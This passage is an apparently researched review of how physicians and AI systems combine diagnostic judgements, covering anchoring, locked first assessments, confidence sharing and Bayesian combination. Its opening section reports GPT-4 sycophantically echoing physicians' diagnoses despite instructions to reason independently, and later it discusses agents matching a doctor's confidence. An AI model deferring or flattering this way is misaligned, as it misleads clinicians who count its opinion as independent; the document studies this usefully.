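The system prompt told GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before it considered the physician's answers. During the sessions, the facilitator noticed that GPT-4's analysis often looked like the physician's. The researchers therefore randomly sampled 58 cases from two of the vignettes, half from each group, and used another model, GPT-4o, to check how many of the physicians' diagnoses reappeared in the AI's list.

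The AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases (14 of 29) when it had seen them and 3% (one of 29) when it had not. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

The instruction probably failed because a language model generates its answer from all the text it is given, including any passage it has been told to disregard. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Sycophancy can also lead an AI to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it later in the conversation.

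This was an unplanned analysis of two vignettes and one model that newer ones have since replaced. The system listed five diagnoses, so it could include all of the physician's and still put its own choice first. The overlap therefore does not show that its leading diagnosis changed or that its answers got worse. But it does undermine the combined table, because a reader would take a diagnosis credited to both the physician and the AI as two independent opinions, and in the second-opinion group the AI may have been repeating the physician's.

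Only the first assessment in each group was therefore independent, the AI's in one group and the physician's in the other. The trial did not test a third option, in which both assess the case independently.

### Anchoring in people

*Who Goes First?* (2022) measured how much an AI's opinion sways experts. In the experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's output. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or above.

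Findings just above and just below the 60% threshold are almost equally likely to be real, so any sudden jump in how often radiologists mark them as present must come largely from the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once marked 20% of findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who answered before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. Across all flagged findings, radiologists marked 71% as present when they saw the output at once and 65% when they saw it later. This gap came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at those themselves.

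Radiologists were 91% accurate when they saw the AI's output immediately and 90% accurate when they saw it later. Overall accuracy is not very informative here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately were more accurate when it was correct (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences are small for a sample of 19, but they are consistent with anchoring.

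When the radiologists went first, however, they hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and those 70 were about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had initially disagreed. Some of this reluctance was reasonable, since only 52% of the AI's flags were correct, but the second opinion was still mostly wasted.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, a paper in *Management Science*, reports a much better result when physicians assess first. Physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed cases. Some received AI advice after making their own diagnosis, some received it alongside the case, and some received none. Those who received the advice afterwards were the most accurate and the best calibrated, and those with no advice did worst. The researchers attribute the success of those who diagnosed first to reading the clinical information more thoroughly and paying closer attention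 to the AI's reasons. These physicians were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

That ability can fail when the AI becomes less accurate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half had to give their own verdict first and could then revise it, a technique called cognitive forcing. All participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

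The two groups performed about equally well overall, although the researchers had predicted that answering first would help people override the failing AI. In the last block, where every verdict from the AI was wrong, people who had seen the verdict first were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for those who had answered first, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance, but it shows no sign of the predicted benefit.

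People who answered first kept the same unaided accuracy throughout, but their confidence in those first answers fell. They gave up some correct answers after seeing the AI's verdict, and in the last three blocks they performed worse with the AI than without it. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The AI also gave only a one-word verdict, whereas the physicians who thought aloud had reasons to examine, which may explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

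### Serial and concurrent work with a diagnostic agent

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared similar orders of assessment using PULSE, an agent that combines a medical language model with searches of the research literature. PULSE alone ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.3% of 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, compared with 34.6% for unaided junior specialists and 23.4% for residents, who have less experience.

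Five junior specialists worked serially, diagnosing each case alone and then revising their answers after reading PULSE's. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked concurrently, seeing PULSE's output along with the case from the start.

| | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|
| PULSE alone | 57.3% |
| Serial, five junior specialists | 47.6% to 56.1% |
| Concurrent, three junior specialists | 45.1% to 59.8% |
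| Concurrent, three residents | 48.8% to 62.2% |

The ranges overlap so much that neither order looks more accurate. The errors did differ, but not in the direction that anchoring would predict. Of the 35 cases PULSE got wrong, each serial specialist ended up right on at most three, while each concurrent physician was right on between three and 14. The concurrent physicians also missed more of the cases that PULSE had solved, between six and 20 each. Huang and colleagues conclude that output available from the start left more room for independent judgement, while output that arrived late drew physicians towards the AI.

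The design is too weak to support that conclusion. The two groups were different people, the paper does not describe random assignment, and the concurrent physicians apparently never diagnosed the cases unaided. Some of them may have been stronger to begin with, or may have read PULSE's output less carefully. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a doctor who answers first will stay independent. The serial specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first answers, far more than the radiologists did, and almost all of their correct final diagnoses were also among PULSE's.

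No order of assessment is consistently more accurate across these experiments. The better reason to record the person's answer first is that it remains available even if they later revise it. In the heart-sound experiment, the first answers were more useful than the revised ones, and a rule could still have combined them with the AI's verdicts.

A record of the first assessment also lets researchers measure reliance on the AI directly. When participants answered before seeing the advice, Berger and colleagues could count how often they switched. For participants who saw the advice first, the researchers had to estimate switching by comparing them with a separate group without AI. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI on a case and 30% of advised people do, an estimated quarter of those who would have disagreed switched. This is a group average, so it can't show whether a particular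 doctor changed their mind.

### A procedure for locked assessments

Azra Bihorac, a physician and teacher of medical AI, suggests a test for hospitals considering a diagnostic tool in *When you work with intelligent machines* (2026). The physician and the AI get the same case, each records an impression before seeing the other's, and the hospital watches what happens when they disagree. A person and an AI agent can also work this way routinely.

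1. Remove conclusions from what the AI will read, and leave the findings in. The doctor's working diagnosis often sits in a referral letter, a scan request or the reason given for a new prescription. In the invented case, a note that the doctor had started a diuretic "for heart failure" would give the answer away.
2. The doctor records up to three diagnoses in order, a probability for each, the findings that weigh most for and against the leading one, and the next step.
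3. The AI answers the same questions in a fresh context, which means a new session without the doctor's answer, earlier conversations or stored notes about the user. The request should be open. "What could explain this?" is suitable, and "Could this be heart failure?" is not.
4. The software locks and time-stamps both answers and then reveals them together. Either side may revise afterwards, but the originals stay on file.
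5. A further session, which receives both answers, sets out where they agree and differ.

The software has to enforce the order, because people and models don't always follow instructions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 70 physicians departed from the procedure, in some cases by pasting in the vignette without their own answers. The AI left out the combined table in 10% of second-opinion cases. Splitting the work into separate sessions, as in steps 3 and 5, avoids having to trust the model to ignore something it has read.

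Asking both sides for the same things also avoids a scoring problem that arose in the trial. The physicians had to give three next steps, but the AI gave seven in no stated order, so the researchers had to assume that its first three were its best. The AI also gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same vignette. A clinic could run the AI several times and keep all the answers, provided it fixes the number of runs beforehand so that a doctor can't keep asking until the AI agrees.

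Locking the first assessments doesn't make them fully independent, because the shared findings include treatments and test orders, which reveal what the doctor suspects even when nobody writes the diagnosis down. Leaving the diuretic off the drug list, however, might mislead the AI more than including it would anchor it. A doctor and an AI who work separately may also reach the same wrong answer if both rely on the same misleading ultrasound report. None of the experiments on timing tested the whole procedure. The closest support is the gain that Zöller and colleagues got from combining independent lists.

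### What it costs, and when the AI can go first

The most obvious drawback of having the doctor assess first is the extra time it may take. In the GPT-4 trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds with AI first and 688 with AI second, a difference that could be chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant after the researchers excluded the six physicians who had not followed the instructions. The veterinary radiologists took about three minutes per image in either order, but those who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 among those who saw its output immediately. They also found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36%. A clinic that requires doctors to assess first in every case should expect complaints and probably shortcuts.

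Committing to a diagnosis first may also make people defensive. *The Devil's Advocate*, a summary by the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school of an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that doctors who receive advice after reaching a conclusion tend to compare the two. This makes any contradiction more noticeable, and senior experts in particular may feel it threatens their standing. Recording a probability with the diagnosis might reduce this defensiveness, because moving from 70% to 40% is easier than admitting a mistake. These experiments did not test that.

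Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first may at least preserve diagnostic skill. Bihorac describes a not yet peer-reviewed experiment with medical students in China that complicates this idea. A week after the researchers withdrew the AI tools, 24.6% of students who had used an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the AI from the start and 9% of those who had worked alone. The experiment used only one test case, and the analysis left out about a fifth of the students. But if the result holds, a struggling learner gains little from simply having to answer first, and more from an AI that asks questions before it offers a diagnosis.

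With a live patient, an AI that stays silent until the doctor has finished may not mention the antibiotic until the patient has gone home. This is another drawback of the procedure, and one that can't be seen in vignettes. One remedy is for the AI to report findings at the start but hold back its diagnosis. It could tell the doctor about the daily nitrofurantoin and the normal ultrasound without mentioning lung injury. Its choice of findings would still hint at the diagnosis, but the doctor could weigh the facts before hearing it.

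Letting the AI give its full opinion first is defensible when waiting is more dangerous than anchoring, as when it flags a probable cardiac event in a crowded emergency department. It is also reasonable when the person can quickly check what the AI points to, or when the doctor is inexperienced and the likely error is never thinking of the disease. Residents who used PULSE from the start ranked the right diagnosis first about twice as often as other residents did unaided. If a clinic has good evidence that the AI is much more accurate than its doctors, the trial by Everett and colleagues gives no reason to expect better accuracy from having the doctor go first.

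A clinic that chooses AI first needs another way to notice when the AI gets worse. Only six of the 48 participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, even though it was wrong every time by the end. The clinic could use locked assessments on a random sample, say one case in ten, and compare both sets of answers with the eventual diagnoses. Most patients would still get the faster procedure, and the sample would show how often the doctors and the AI are each right when neither has influenced the other.

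## Combining two judgements by how confident each side is

Once a doctor and an AI agent have each recorded a diagnosis and a probability, the simplest way to settle a disagreement is to follow whichever side is more confident. Psychologists have tested this idea mostly on pairs of people making quick visual judgements, because such tasks let them measure each person's ability precisely. In those experiments, sharing confidence can make a pair either more or less accurate than its better member.

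### Two observers and a faint target

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) reports the best-known experiment. Two people watched separate screens, which showed two brief displays one after the other. Each display contained six striped patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose which display contained that patch. If they chose differently, they talked for as long as they liked and agreed on a joint answer.

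Pairs whose members saw about equally well were more accurate than their better member, even if nobody told them which answers had been correct. But when one member was much better at the visual task, the pair did worse than that member alone.

The explanation depends on sensitivity, which measures how small a difference in contrast a person can reliably detect. Each person's impression of the difference is the true difference plus random noise. If σ is the standard deviation of that noise (roughly, its typical size), sensitivity *s* is 1/σ, ignoring a constant that doesn't affect the argument.

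### How much a pair gains by sharing confidence

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) explains the results with a model called weighted confidence sharing. Let *d* be the true difference in contrast, positive if the target is in the second display. The two people perceive *x*₁ and *x*₂, which both equal *d* on average. The model assumes that each person communicates their impression divided by their noise, *x*₁/σ₁ or *x*₂/σ₂. A large positive number means "I'm sure it was the second", and a large negative one means "I'm sure it was the first". The pair adds the two numbers and chooses the second display if the total is positive.

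The total averages *d*(*s*₁ + *s*₂). Each number has a standard deviation of 1, so if the two people's noise is independent, the total has a standard deviation of √2. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the pair's sensitivity:

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

If person 1 is the more sensitive of the two, the pair does better than person 1 alone only when (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 > *s*₁, which requires *s*₂/*s*₁ to exceed √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If person 2 has less than about 41% of person 1's sensitivity, the pair does worse than person 1 would alone.

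An ideal pair would avoid this loss by multiplying each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding, so that a poor observer's certainty counted for less. The pair's sensitivity would be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is always higher than either member's. The table compares the two rules when the stronger member has a sensitivity of 1. The percentages are for a contrast difference that the stronger member judges correctly 84% of the time.

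| Weaker member's sensitivity | Weaker member alone | Pair sharing confidence | Ideal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 1.41 (92%) | 1.41 (92%) |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.06 (86%) | 1.12 (87%) |
| 0.3 | 62% | 0.92 (82%) | 1.04 (85%) |

At 0.5 the pair still gains a little, but at 0.3 it loses two points, whereas an ideal pair would gain one. The unequal pairs in the 2010 experiment fell clearly short of the ideal but did about as well as weighted confidence sharing predicts. Bahrami and colleagues explain that a statement of confidence mixes the strength of an impression with the reliability of the person who had it, and the listener can't separate the two.

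*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2021) tested the threshold on 17 pairs who were not allowed to talk. When two partners disagreed, they settled the answer by moving linked handles, and each could feel how hard the other was pushing. Pairs with a sensitivity ratio above 0.4 outperformed their better member, and pairs below it did worse, although there were only a handful of them. The pairs in this study took about 3 seconds to agree, compared with about 14 for pairs who had talked in the earlier work. A crude signal of confidence can therefore be enough for a choice between two options.

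Adding the two signed confidence ratings always gives the more confident person's answer, because the larger rating determines the sign of the total. A formula could therefore combine the judgements without a conversation. Koriat (2012) tested people separately, later matched those of similar ability into virtual pairs, and took the more confident answer each time. The virtual pairs outperformed their better member, although the partners had never communicated.

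The formula does less well when the partners are unequal. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) applied it to 29 real pairs and found a gain only when the weaker member had more than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity. This threshold is higher than the theoretical 41%, probably because confidence ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. The pairs' own joint decisions were as good as the formula's when the partners were similar, and better when the partners differed. Pairs tended to side with the member whose confidence was the better guide to accuracy, while the formula ignored how well each member's confidence tracked accuracy.

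Bang and colleagues also tried putting both members' ratings on a common scale first, so that a habitually confident person would not win every argument. This slightly helped pairs of similar ability but slightly hurt unequal pairs, whose difference in confidence partly reflected a real difference in ability. Rescaling a strong AI's confidence to match a doctor's average would carry the same risk.

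The 100-case example shows roughly what these thresholds mean for a doctor and an AI. Suppose every case is an equally hard choice between two diseases, and the doctor and the AI make independent errors. A doctor who is right 75% of the time then has 60% of the sensitivity of an AI that is right 87% of the time, and if they shared their confidence perfectly, the pair would be right about 90% of the time. With the improved AI, which is right 94% of the time, the ratio drops to 43% and almost all of the gain disappears. Real diagnoses involve many possible answers and some shared errors, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that comparing confidence adds little when the AI is strong, even if both sides report it honestly.

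### When the more confident side is wrong

Following the more confident side works only if confidence and accuracy go together. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, separated questions that most people answer correctly from questions that most people get wrong. On both kinds of question, people in the majority were more confident, so choosing the more confident answer outperformed the better member of a virtual pair when most people were right but made decisions worse when most people were wrong.

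Confidence in these experiments followed how widely people shared an answer, not whether it was true. Bower, describing Koriat's work in *Two heads sometimes better than one*, writes that majority opinions on matters of general knowledge are frequently correct. But when a question has a tempting wrong answer, the widely shared answer can be false. Someone asked whether Russia or Bangladesh has more people may confidently choose Russia because its land area is so much larger, but Bangladesh has more.

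Medical cases can also have a tempting wrong answer. Most doctors would probably be confident that an older patient with breathlessness, crackles and swollen ankles had heart failure, even when the cause was an antibiotic. An AI that learned from what doctors write may confidently make the same mistake. Comparing its confidence with the doctor's would not expose the error, and neither would asking a third party who had learned from the same books.

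Pairs also tend to give each member's opinion the same weight. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, describes this equality bias and suggests that people may treat each other as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a hard decision. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* reports that the better member gives the weaker one's opinion too much weight, and the weaker member gives the better one's too little. These findings come from pairs of people. A doctor may not feel social pressure to treat software as an equal, but could still give its opinion the wrong weight without a record of how often each has been right.

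In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026), 105 pairs answered general-knowledge questions alone, after seeing a partner's answer and confidence rating, or after discussion. Partners' confidence quickly converged whether they talked or only saw ratings. This confidence matching can be useful because it stops a habitually confident person from dominating, but it predicted better accuracy only when partners saw ratings without talking. Discussion produced the most accurate answers overall, and matching did not explain the gain.

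Matching can also inflate confidence. Blanchard and colleagues cite earlier work in which the less confident partner's rating rose more than the more confident partner's fell, so the pair became surer without necessarily becoming more accurate. Matching can also hide a difference in ability that the pair needs to know about. If an AI agent adjusts its tone to a doctor's certainty, the doctor can no longer use the agent's confidence to judge how likely it is to be right. This is another reason to record both probabilities before they talk.

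### Counting the same evidence twice

When two people are both 80% sure of the same diagnosis, the pair should sometimes be more than 80% sure. How much more depends on whether they have different evidence.

Bayes' rule can combine two judgements when their evidence is independent. Suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone examines the patient, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. If a doctor's findings raise the probability to 80%, the odds become 4 to 1, so the findings have a combined likelihood ratio of 4. If an AI agent reaches 80% from entirely different findings, those findings also have a combined ratio of 4. The combined odds are 1 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%.

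If both sides relied on the same ultrasound report, the second opinion adds no evidence and the answer stays at 80%. In most real cases, the evidence overlaps only partly. Suppose the odds start even, a shared finding doubles them, and each side also has one finding of its own that doubles them again. Each side alone would report 4 to 1, but together they have three independent findings, which give 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

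The starting rate is itself a piece of shared evidence. If each side has already included it in its own probability, multiplying their odds counts it twice, so the pair has to divide by it once:

combined odds = (doctor's odds × AI's odds)/starting odds

In the invented case, the doctor puts heart failure at 70% and the agent puts it at 20%. The combined probability is 37% if half of such patients have heart failure, and 58% if only 30% do. The lower starting rate gives the higher answer because the doctor's 70% then represents much stronger evidence for heart failure, while the agent's 20% represents weaker evidence against it. Averaging gives 45% either way. The formula assumes that the doctor and the agent started from the same rate and otherwise used evidence that does not overlap.

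Treating overlapping reports as independent is a mistake called correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. One positive result raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Two independent positive results raise it to 83.1%. If the AI merely reproduced the doctor's reading, the probability would still be 6.5%, but a doctor who mistook the AI's result for an independent opinion might start treatment.

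Their main result concerns a person who estimates an unknown quantity, sees the AI's estimate and combines the two as if they were independent. The precision of evidence is 1 divided by the variance of its error. In the visual experiments, precision is the square of the sensitivity. Let *p*₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, *p*ₕ that of the person's own evidence and *p*ₐ that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

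If λ is below one-half, even a weak AI improves the person's estimates. Above one-half, the AI helps only if

*p*ₐ > (*p*₀ + *p*ₕ)(2λ − 1)

A weaker AI makes the person worse, because it repeats more than it adds and the person counts the repetition as confirmation. Complementary performance requires

λ < 1/2 + *p*ₕ/(2(*p*₀ + *p*ₕ))

and an AI that is not too strong. Suppose that *p*₀ and *p*ₕ are both 1. If a quarter of the AI's evidence is shared, the assisted person does best until the AI is about 2.6 times as precise as the person. If two-thirds is shared, an AI with less than 0.67 of the person's precision does harm, and one with more than 1.11 times that precision would do better alone. If more than three-quarters is shared, the assisted person is never the best of the three options.

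A person who accounted perfectly for the overlap between their own information and the AI's would benefit from any AI that offered something new, and would never do worse than the AI alone. The losses in the model therefore come entirely from the person's failure to account for overlap correctly. Amin and colleagues recommend training people to notice overlap, and training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided the AI keeps using the same information. New sensors, or a change in what doctors look at, would alter it.

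This is a theory without an experiment, and it assumes that people know exactly how reliable they and the AI are. It also assumes that they give the AI full weight, whereas people in the experiments on switching mostly kept their own answers. That reluctance to switch would limit double-counting when the person and the AI disagree, but it wouldn't prevent false confirmation when they agree.

The theory also applies to vignette studies, where a doctor and an AI read the same page. They share much of their evidence about the patient, so their agreement should count for less than it would at a bedside. They may still interpret the page using different knowledge, which is presumably why the combined lists in the study by Zöller and colleagues did better than individual ones. The simplest safeguard is for both to list the findings behind their probabilities, so that they count a shared finding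 only once.

### Radiologists and an AI that each used the other's judgement

Most studies test whether AI helps people, but *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether people could help the AI. Eleven consultant radiologists from London hospitals, with 5 to 20 years' experience, looked at brain scans from patients with tumours. They predicted whether any tumour would light up after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that some patients should avoid. They saw only scans taken without gadolinium, and the researchers checked the predictions against scans taken with it.

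Each radiologist judged 100 cases, half of which contained tumour that lit up, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Within the same week, they judged the cases again with the AI's prediction. The AI was a neural network that marks tumour on scans, not a language model, so it could not discuss the cases with the radiologists. The researchers supported the AI with a formula that added a radiologist's answer and confidence to the AI's prediction. They used cases outside the test set to tune how much weight the radiologist received and how uncertain the AI had to be before the formula included the radiologist's input.

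| | Balanced accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% | 65.8% to 73.9% |
| Radiologist with AI | 74.3% | 71.1% to 77.5% |
| AI alone | 82.4% | 77.4% to 87.4% |
| AI with radiologist | 84.1% | 79.1% to 89.1% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to scans with and without tumour that lights up. Eight of the 11 radiologists improved with the AI, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse. When they made the final decision, the radiologists as a group still scored eight points below the AI alone. The formula did slightly better than the AI alone because it raised fewer false alarms. It correctly classified 77.9% of scans without such tumour, compared with 72.7% for the AI, though the share of tumours it detected was one point lower.

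The AI's improvement of 1.7 points is small compared with its confidence interval, so it is weak evidence that the AI benefited. The size is plausible, though, because weighted confidence sharing would predict about 85% for an AI and a radiologist with these scores if their errors were independent. A formula can approach that figure because its weights are based on how reliable each side's confidence was in earlier cases. A radiologist looking at an AI's prediction usually doesn't have that information.

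The change in the radiologists' calibration was larger. A perfectly calibrated radiologist's accuracy would rise by ten percentage points with each extra point of confidence on the ten-point scale. The radiologists' accuracy rose by about five percentage points without the AI and 10.5 with it. With the AI, their confidence rose from 7.1 to 7.6 on correct answers and fell slightly, from 6.4 to 6.1, on wrong ones. One explanation is that agreeing with a fairly accurate AI is evidence that an answer is right, and disagreeing with it is a reason for doubt.

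On its own, the AI was badly overconfident, with a confidence of 10 out of 10 on every case it got wrong. With the radiologists' support, this fell to 6.7, compared with 8.4 on the cases it got right. But the paper also reports that the AI's average confidence rose with support, from 8.2 to 8.6. That is impossible if confidence fell on both correct and incorrect answers, so the direction of the change is uncertain.

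The radiologists always worked alone first, so some of their improvement may have come from seeing the scans a second time. Ruffle and colleagues chose this order because a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction might remember it. They also report that radiologists agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's predictions, and count this as a benefit. Greater consistency is useful to a hospital, but two radiologists who have seen the same prediction no longer give independent opinions, so combining their answers risks counting the AI's evidence twice.

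### How much a language model's confidence is worth

A user can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage, which the model generates as text like the rest of its answer. Software can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answer is the same, a measure called self-consistency. The two measures can differ, because a model may write "90% sure" and then give a different diagnosis on the next attempt.

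*Knowledge Is More Than Performance* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy for both medical students and AI models. The students, in their clinical years, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4-Turbo, since replaced by newer models, answered the same questions, and the researchers estimated its confidence from its self-consistency over five attempts at each. Both the students and the models were also more likely to change their answers after discussion when their confidence was low.

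The students then chose which questions to discuss with the model, and both sides answered again. Across 30 pairs, the member that started out stronger, usually the model, improved from 76.7% to 82.6%, and the weaker member improved from 52.7% to 81.3%. Both ended above the stronger member's original score, which did not happen in most of the trials with physicians.

Sheffer and colleagues attribute this to knowledge diversity, meaning that one side tends to answer correctly on questions where the other is unsure. They calculated how much a pair could gain by switching answers at the right levels of confidence. For students and GPT-4-Turbo, the possible gain was 7.3 percentage points, mostly from the fifth of questions on which the stronger side had low confidence. For pairs drawn from three stronger models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus), it was only 0.3 points, and the better model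 did slightly worse after discussion. A second model may therefore add little to a first, however confident both are, because they tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

The students chose which questions to discuss and probably favoured those they found hard, so the gains would be smaller across a whole exam. Multiple-choice questions also make self-consistency easy to measure. With an open diagnosis, software would first have to match differently worded answers, as in the study by Zöller and colleagues. The problem Koriat described also remains, because a model that gives the same wrong diagnosis five times out of five looks completely confident.

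The experiment also doesn't show whether people can read a model's confidence correctly. The researchers measured confidence by the model's self-consistency, while the students talked with the model and could judge it by its wording and reasons. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that even between people, the same words or number can stand for very different degrees of uncertainty. Presentation can also distort the message, as the red flags did for the veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing people the AI's confidence brought no significant benefit.

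A clinic can check an agent's percentages against its own past cases. If the agent gave its leading diagnosis 90% in 200 cases and was right in 150, its "90%" means 75% in that clinic, and the software should display 75%. This correction can reverse a decision. Suppose two diseases start out equally likely, and the agent and a doctor favour different ones on independent evidence. If the doctor is 80% confident, combining the judgements gives the agent's diagnosis a probability of 69% when the agent's figure is left at 90%, but 43% when it is corrected to 75%.

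The clinic should do the same for its doctors, although few of them will have 200 recorded probabilities with known outcomes. It would also have to repeat the check whenever the developer updates the model, because the same percentage may mean something different in a new version. If there are too few records for a formula, an agent's low confidence can still be a reason to look again, and the two sides can exchange revised probabilities as new findings arrive.

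## Exchanging findings over several rounds

A doctor and an AI agent can also go back and forth, each revising an estimate after hearing the other's. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which two people with different information must end up at the same probability. These conditions are demanding, and even when they are met, the two can agree on a probability that their combined findings don't support.

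### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. A prior is what someone believes before seeing any findings, and a posterior is what they believe afterwards. For a doctor and an AI agent to have the same prior, they must agree on how common diseases such as heart failure are, and on how often each combination of findings occurs with each disease.

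Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann notes that if two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, the posteriors become common knowledge.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the doctor puts the probability of a disease at 70% and the agent puts it at 40%. Consider all the patients who fit what is common knowledge between the doctor and the agent. The doctor's own findings divide these patients into groups, and the doctor's estimate must be 70% in every group, or the 70% would not be common knowledge. So 70% of all these patients have the disease. The agent's findings divide the same patients differently, but the same argument shows that 40% of them have it, which is a contradiction.

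The doctor and the agent can each know the other's estimate and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann's paper, four types of patient are equally common. Only the doctor can listen for crackles, only the agent has the blood test, and both know the table.

| Patient type | Crackles | Blood test | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Normal | Yes |
| B | Yes | Normal | No |
| C | No | Normal | No |
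| D | No | Raised | Yes |

The patient is type A. The doctor hears crackles, which leaves types A and B, so the doctor's estimate is 50%. The agent sees a normal blood test, which leaves A, B and C, so its estimate is 33%. The estimates differ even though each can work out the other's from the table before either has spoken. The theorem doesn't apply because the agent can't tell whether the doctor knows the agent's estimate. The agent can't rule out type C, and if the patient were type C, the doctor wouldn't know whether the agent's estimate was 33% or 100%.

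### How a repeated number can carry information

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) extends the theorem to a conversation in which two people with the same prior take turns announcing their estimates, and each revises after every announcement. They always reach agreement if the number of possible findings is finite. The conversation in the example has three steps.

1. The doctor says 50%. The agent learns nothing, because the doctor would say 50% about any of the four types.
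2. The agent says 33%. This rules out type D, for which the agent would have said 100%. The doctor had already ruled out D and stays at 50%, but a doctor who had heard no crackles would now know that the patient was type C, and would drop to 0%.
3. The doctor says 50% again. The agent can now rule out type C, and moves to 50%.

The doctor's estimate never changed, but the agent learned something new when the doctor repeated it after hearing "33%". Averaging the two estimates, to about 42%, would have given the wrong answer. In this kind of exchange, each side infers which findings could have produced the other's estimate. The doctor could have saved two steps by saying "I hear crackles".

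Working backwards is harder when neither side knows how much evidence the other has. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Someone who has seen one toss land heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and someone who has seen one tail gives it 1/3. If each knows that the other saw a single toss, both move to 1/2. But a person who has seen three heads and one tail also says 2/3. If one person has seen a single head and the other has seen one head and three tails, they still announce 2/3 and 1/3, but the right answer from all five tosses is 3/7, or 43%. Aumann's result implies that two people who don't know each other's number of tosses would still agree eventually if they kept exchanging revised estimates, but the calculations soon become too difficult for a busy clinic.

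Matching estimates don't show that the exchange is complete. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a case in which two perfect reasoners say 25%, 25%, 25%, 25%, and then 75% and 75%. Each repetition rules something out, until one of them can work out the answer. A pair that stopped at the first match would settle on 25% when their combined findings supported 75%. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that almost any finite series of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation. The only exception is that when one side claims complete certainty, the other must agree at once. Someone who reads only the estimates therefore can't tell whether a doctor who never changed theirs was being stubborn.

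People often do keep disagreeing. Aumann suggests that they may not share a prior, or that each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning, even while respecting the other's judgement. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four further assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out, including common knowledge of which prior the two people share and common knowledge that each updates correctly. A doctor has little reason to assume either about a language model, which learned from text and may treat a finding differently from one day to the next.

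Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, add that disagreements can persist even when they are common knowledge. In their experiment, people's opinions moved apart when they had to condense two-dimensional information into a one-dimensional opinion, and a probability of heart failure condenses information with far more than two dimensions.

### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

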